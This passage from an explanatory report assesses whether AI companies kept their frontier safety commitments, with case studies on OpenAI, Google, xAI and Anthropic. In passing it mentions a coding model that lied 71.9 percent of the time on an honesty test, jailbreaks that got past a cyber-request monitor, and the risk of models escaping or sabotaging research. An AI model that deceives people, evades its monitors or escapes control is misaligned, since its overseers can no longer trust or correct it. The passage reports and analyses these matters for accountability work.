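The state would then have to prove that the company broke a definite promise, and Astra shows how difficult this could be. Prosecutors who thought that OpenAI should have stopped all training would first need to show that the Preparedness Framework was part of the framework covered by the law. They would then have to persuade a court to reject the company's narrow reading of the halt, even though the framework's wording partly supports that reading.

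Outsiders may not learn much from California's records either. The state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due from January 2027, but it will contain only anonymised, combined information. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

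## Judging whether a commitment was kept

With no ruling from a regulator or court to rely on, journalists, watchdog groups and researchers have done most of the judging. They often talk past one another, because a framework contains many promises and a company can keep one and break another on the same day. It works better to pick a single promise and ask the same six questions about it:

1. Which text was in force that day?
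2. Had the model met the threshold, and who says so?
3. Were the required safeguards in place, and since when?
4. What did the company release or train in between?
5. Did it invoke an exception?
6. Did it change the text first?

Companies often replace their frameworks, so anyone judging whether a commitment was kept has to find the version that applied at the time. For example, Anthropic found in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower AI-research threshold. That finding has to be judged against version 2.2 of its policy, not version 3.0, which replaced it two weeks later.

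A company may also have two documents in force at once, as OpenAI does. Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Gallagher considers the framework much thinner than Anthropic's main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic could break its main policy without breaking the law.

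Outsiders can rarely test a company's finding about a threshold. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, and the founder of the Midas Project, who both thought that an OpenAI model in internal use appeared to have met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. They were comparing the published definition with accounts of what the model had done, and outsiders can often do no more than that. Anyone judging a commitment should therefore say whose finding they are relying on. If, as a precaution, a company treats a model as having crossed a threshold, it is fair to hold the company to the matching safeguards, since it has told the public that it is applying them.

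Judging whether a developer kept a commitment to add safeguards requires knowing when they were in place and having some evidence that they work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, provides both. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in the monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because it would also watch for suspicious accounts and could fix jailbreaks as they became known. The monitor was clearly in place at release, but it is harder to judge whether it was good enough.

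Missing safeguards matter only if the company did something in the meantime that required them. When that activity is training or internal use, a judge usually has to rely on what the company discloses.

An exception has to be in the text already, and the company should say openly when it is relying on one. If the company explains afterwards that it never meant the rule to cover this kind of model, it is making a different defence, about what the rule means. A "clarification" should count as a change if a careful reader of the old text would have expected something else.

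### Five verdicts

The answers lead to one of five verdicts. For a promise with a deadline instead of a threshold, the deadline takes the threshold's place.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | A model met the threshold, or the company treated it as having done so, and the company did what the text required in time |
| Broken | A model met the threshold, and the company did less than the text required or did it late, with no written exception to cover this |
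| Changed before it fell due | The company removed or weakened the requirement before any model met the threshold |
| Never triggered | No model met the threshold, so the company owed nothing |
| Cannot be checked | The public evidence or the wording leaves a decisive question open |

Suppose a model meets a threshold on 3 March and the promised safeguards are ready on 20 March. The company has kept its promise if it releases the model on 25 March, and broken it if it releases the model on 10 March. If the company deleted the requirement on 1 March, the verdict is "changed before it fell due", even if it releases the model on 10 March. Deleting the requirement on 5 March would be too late, because the company would already owe the safeguards. The deletion on 1 March would look much worse if the company had seen preliminary test results in February, so a verdict of "changed" should mention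 what the company knew at the time.

A company that uses a written exception has kept its commitment if it meets the exception's conditions, although the public gets less protection than the main promise offered. A promise that was never triggered provides no evidence about whether the company would keep it.

Disputes are often about wording that allows two readings. A reading based on the published words should carry more weight than one based on what the company later says it meant, because the public could rely only on the words. If the words support both readings about equally well, the verdict should be "cannot be checked".

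### What the large studies measured

Three groups have scored many companies at once. Their percentages and grades are not directly comparable because one group examined conduct, another graded documents, and the third combined the two.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the conduct of the 16 companies that agreed, between July 2023 and July 2024, to eight pledges negotiated by the Biden administration. The researchers split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence that each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

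The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing safety information with the government. The average score for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

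These scores combine some of the five verdicts. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so it covers both broken promises and promises that outsiders cannot check. Apart from the pledge to report publicly, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A score of one can include promises that were never triggered. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking, which marks audio and images as AI-made, but half of them made no models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84 percent.

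The White House pledges were also mostly unconditional. Companies promised to test their models, share information and protect their weights whatever the tests showed. The main condition concerned which models the pledges covered. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any yet released, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best. The pledges set no capability at which a company had to stop. A high score therefore shows that a company publishes evidence of ordinary safety work, which costs much less than holding back a product. Some companies may have been doing this work anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's business practices better.

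*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the text of the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises earned more points than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere, in last place, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its rivals would have scored 54 percent.

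Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and scored it against a deliberately demanding standard, so Anthropic's 34 percent doesn't mean that it kept a third of its promises. A company that ignored detailed promises could outscore one that kept vague ones. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 percent.

Their results still help predict which promises will be hard to judge. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. By contrast, ten of the 12 scored at least 50 percent on explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. An outsider can often find out who will decide, but not what result would oblige the company to stop.

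The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses both companies' conduct and their documents. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to privacy and military use. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1.

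The index can't confirm that a company did what it reported. The institute says it had to assume that official reports were truthful, and four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. One of the reviewers also founded Encode, whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework. Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect Astra.

The finding closest to a judgement on compliance is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Under the five verdicts, such a promise counts as changed. Whether the company changed it before it fell due depends on what its models could do at the time.

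The difference between documents and conduct is clearest for Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead, by 21 percent to 20 percent, because its framework describes threats and monitoring in more detail. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who also considered what the companies did, put Google DeepMind well ahead. None of the three studies tracks individual conditional promises from the threshold to the release. Readers who want that have to rely on investigations of particular cases, many of them by campaigners.

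### How many companies published a framework on time

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish a framework. That promise is easier to judge because it had a deadline. The UK and South Korean governments last added names to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due.

METR's list from shortly after the deadline shows frameworks from 11 of the 20 companies, including a draft from xAI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and the other seven had produced nothing. At most 11 companies therefore met the deadline, or ten if a draft doesn't count.

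NVIDIA then became the twelfth signatory to publish a framework. METR counted 12 in March 2025 and still listed 12 in December 2025, or 60 percent of the signatories. So most of the companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks had not published at all. Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026.

A company could also publish a framework without fulfilling the whole pledge. The Midas Project (2025) graded the 16 original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly met every part of the pledge. Meta was one of the ten, although it had published a framework. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The grades are partly a judgement of quality, since the Midas Project criticised even the better frameworks for vague thresholds.

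A published framework may not be fully in use. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, basing the Anthropic listing on the company's own survey response. It lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still being implemented two years after the summit.

### OpenAI's Codex release

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber capabilities. Its framework at the time required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without these safeguards. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53.

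OpenAI had answered part of this in the model's safety report. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, judged that the model lacked that autonomy. The company told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

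OpenAI's rule, as the company describes it, makes some sense, because a model that can hack but can't carry out a long plan is less likely to succeed in escaping or sabotaging research. OpenAI had also been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for about five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. OpenAI itself disclosed the problem with the wording.

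The case against OpenAI is stronger, however. The company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It treated the model as High for cyber because it couldn't rule that capability out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy, where its tests were weaker. The safety report also contains evidence of long-range autonomy, as government testers at CAISI saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis.

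OpenAI also acknowledged that its internal monitoring examined activity only after the fact and would not have been an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment. So its defence depends almost entirely on the claim that the requirement didn't apply. According to Nolan, Encode's Nathan Calvin objected that OpenAI had neither admitted that it didn't follow its plan nor updated it before the release, and that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the language clear.

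OpenAI probably broke the promise as it was written. It acknowledged that its wording could suggest the safeguards applied to any High cyber model, and it published its narrower interpretation with the release that relied on that interpretation. The main remaining doubt is whether its internal use counted as "large-scale". A court might be more forgiving about ambiguous wording. California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the state was investigating.

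### Google's missing and late reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no report because the company considered the release "experimental".

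Google then published a six-page model card (a short report on the model and its tests) and said it would publish a fuller one when it released the final version. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the document "meager". According to Fortune (2025), a longer report appeared in late June, three months after the launch, and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust in August. Google also confirmed that it had given the UK AI Security Institute access to the model only after the release.

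Google's best defence is that companies had promised to report their models' capabilities publicly, but not on the day of release. Other companies' reporting was no better at the time. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail, and OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

Still, a safety report is most useful when people start using the model, and calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the risk if anyone can use it. Google went against the purpose of the pledge, but no one can show that the report was late, because the pledge set no deadline. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment clearly, which would have settled the argument. A drafter could require the report by the day anyone outside the company and its testers can use the model.

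A February 2026 dispute about Google concerned a promise closer to an if-then commitment. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Gallagher reports, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The score is 2.7 times as high, which looks like a material increase.

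Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If Google did the extra tests before the launch, it may well have kept its promise. Its reply to Gallagher didn't include the results or their dates, so outsiders can't tell.

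### xAI's deadline and its honesty limit

xAI had a draft framework in February 2025 and published a fuller version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. Gallagher describes the draft as consisting largely of placeholders. In xAI's favour, the draft was public on time and, according to Stelling and colleagues, contained specific capability thresholds. But companies had promised a framework, and a draft doesn't commit its author to anything.

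Whether a commitment was kept can depend on which text was in force, as those thresholds show. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Stelling and colleagues point out that the model exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The final version, published a month later, no longer contained them. If the draft had been binding, xAI would have removed the requirement after a model had triggered it, and the verdict could have been "broken". Because it was only a draft, its thresholds did not bind xAI. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results.

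The August framework included a limit that is unusually easy to check. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger with a coding model, which can act as an agent, than with a chatbot.

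xAI could also argue that the limit was only a guideline, which it couldn't break. The passage of the framework that METR quotes outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute also found no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a deployment decision, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding. But xAI's actual defence was that the rule didn't cover this model, which implies that there was a rule. Unless the text exempted coding models, "broken" is the better verdict, though it is less certain than the verdict on the missed deadline. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. xAI may have begun to take the limit seriously, or it may have adjusted the model until it just passed.

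### The verdicts applied

Some of the best-known cases involve more than one promise, so they need more than one verdict. "On its own account" means the evidence comes mainly from the company.

| Promise | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with no audio or image models: watermark AI-made content | Never triggered | They had nothing to watermark |
| xAI: publish a framework by 10 February 2025 | Broken | It had only a draft until August |
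| xAI: deploy no model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | Broken, if the limit was binding | Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% |
| OpenAI: protect against misalignment when using a High cyber model internally | Probably broken | It relied on a narrower reading that it published with GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Google: report publicly on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cannot be checked | The full report took three months, but the pledge set no deadline |
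| Google: evaluate Deep Think again after a large improvement | Cannot be checked | Google says it ran more tests but gave no results or dates |
| Anthropic: apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Kept, on its own account | It activated them at launch without waiting for proof of danger |
| Anthropic: include protection against insiders in ASL-3 | Changed before it fell due | It narrowed the requirement eight days before activation |
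| OpenAI: protect Astra during development | Kept, on its own account | It tightened security before it confirmed the Critical rating |
| OpenAI: halt Astra's development | Cannot be checked | The wording allows a partial halt, and OpenAI didn't publish how much work it stopped |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Changed before it fell due | It withdrew the promise before finding that any model required a pause |
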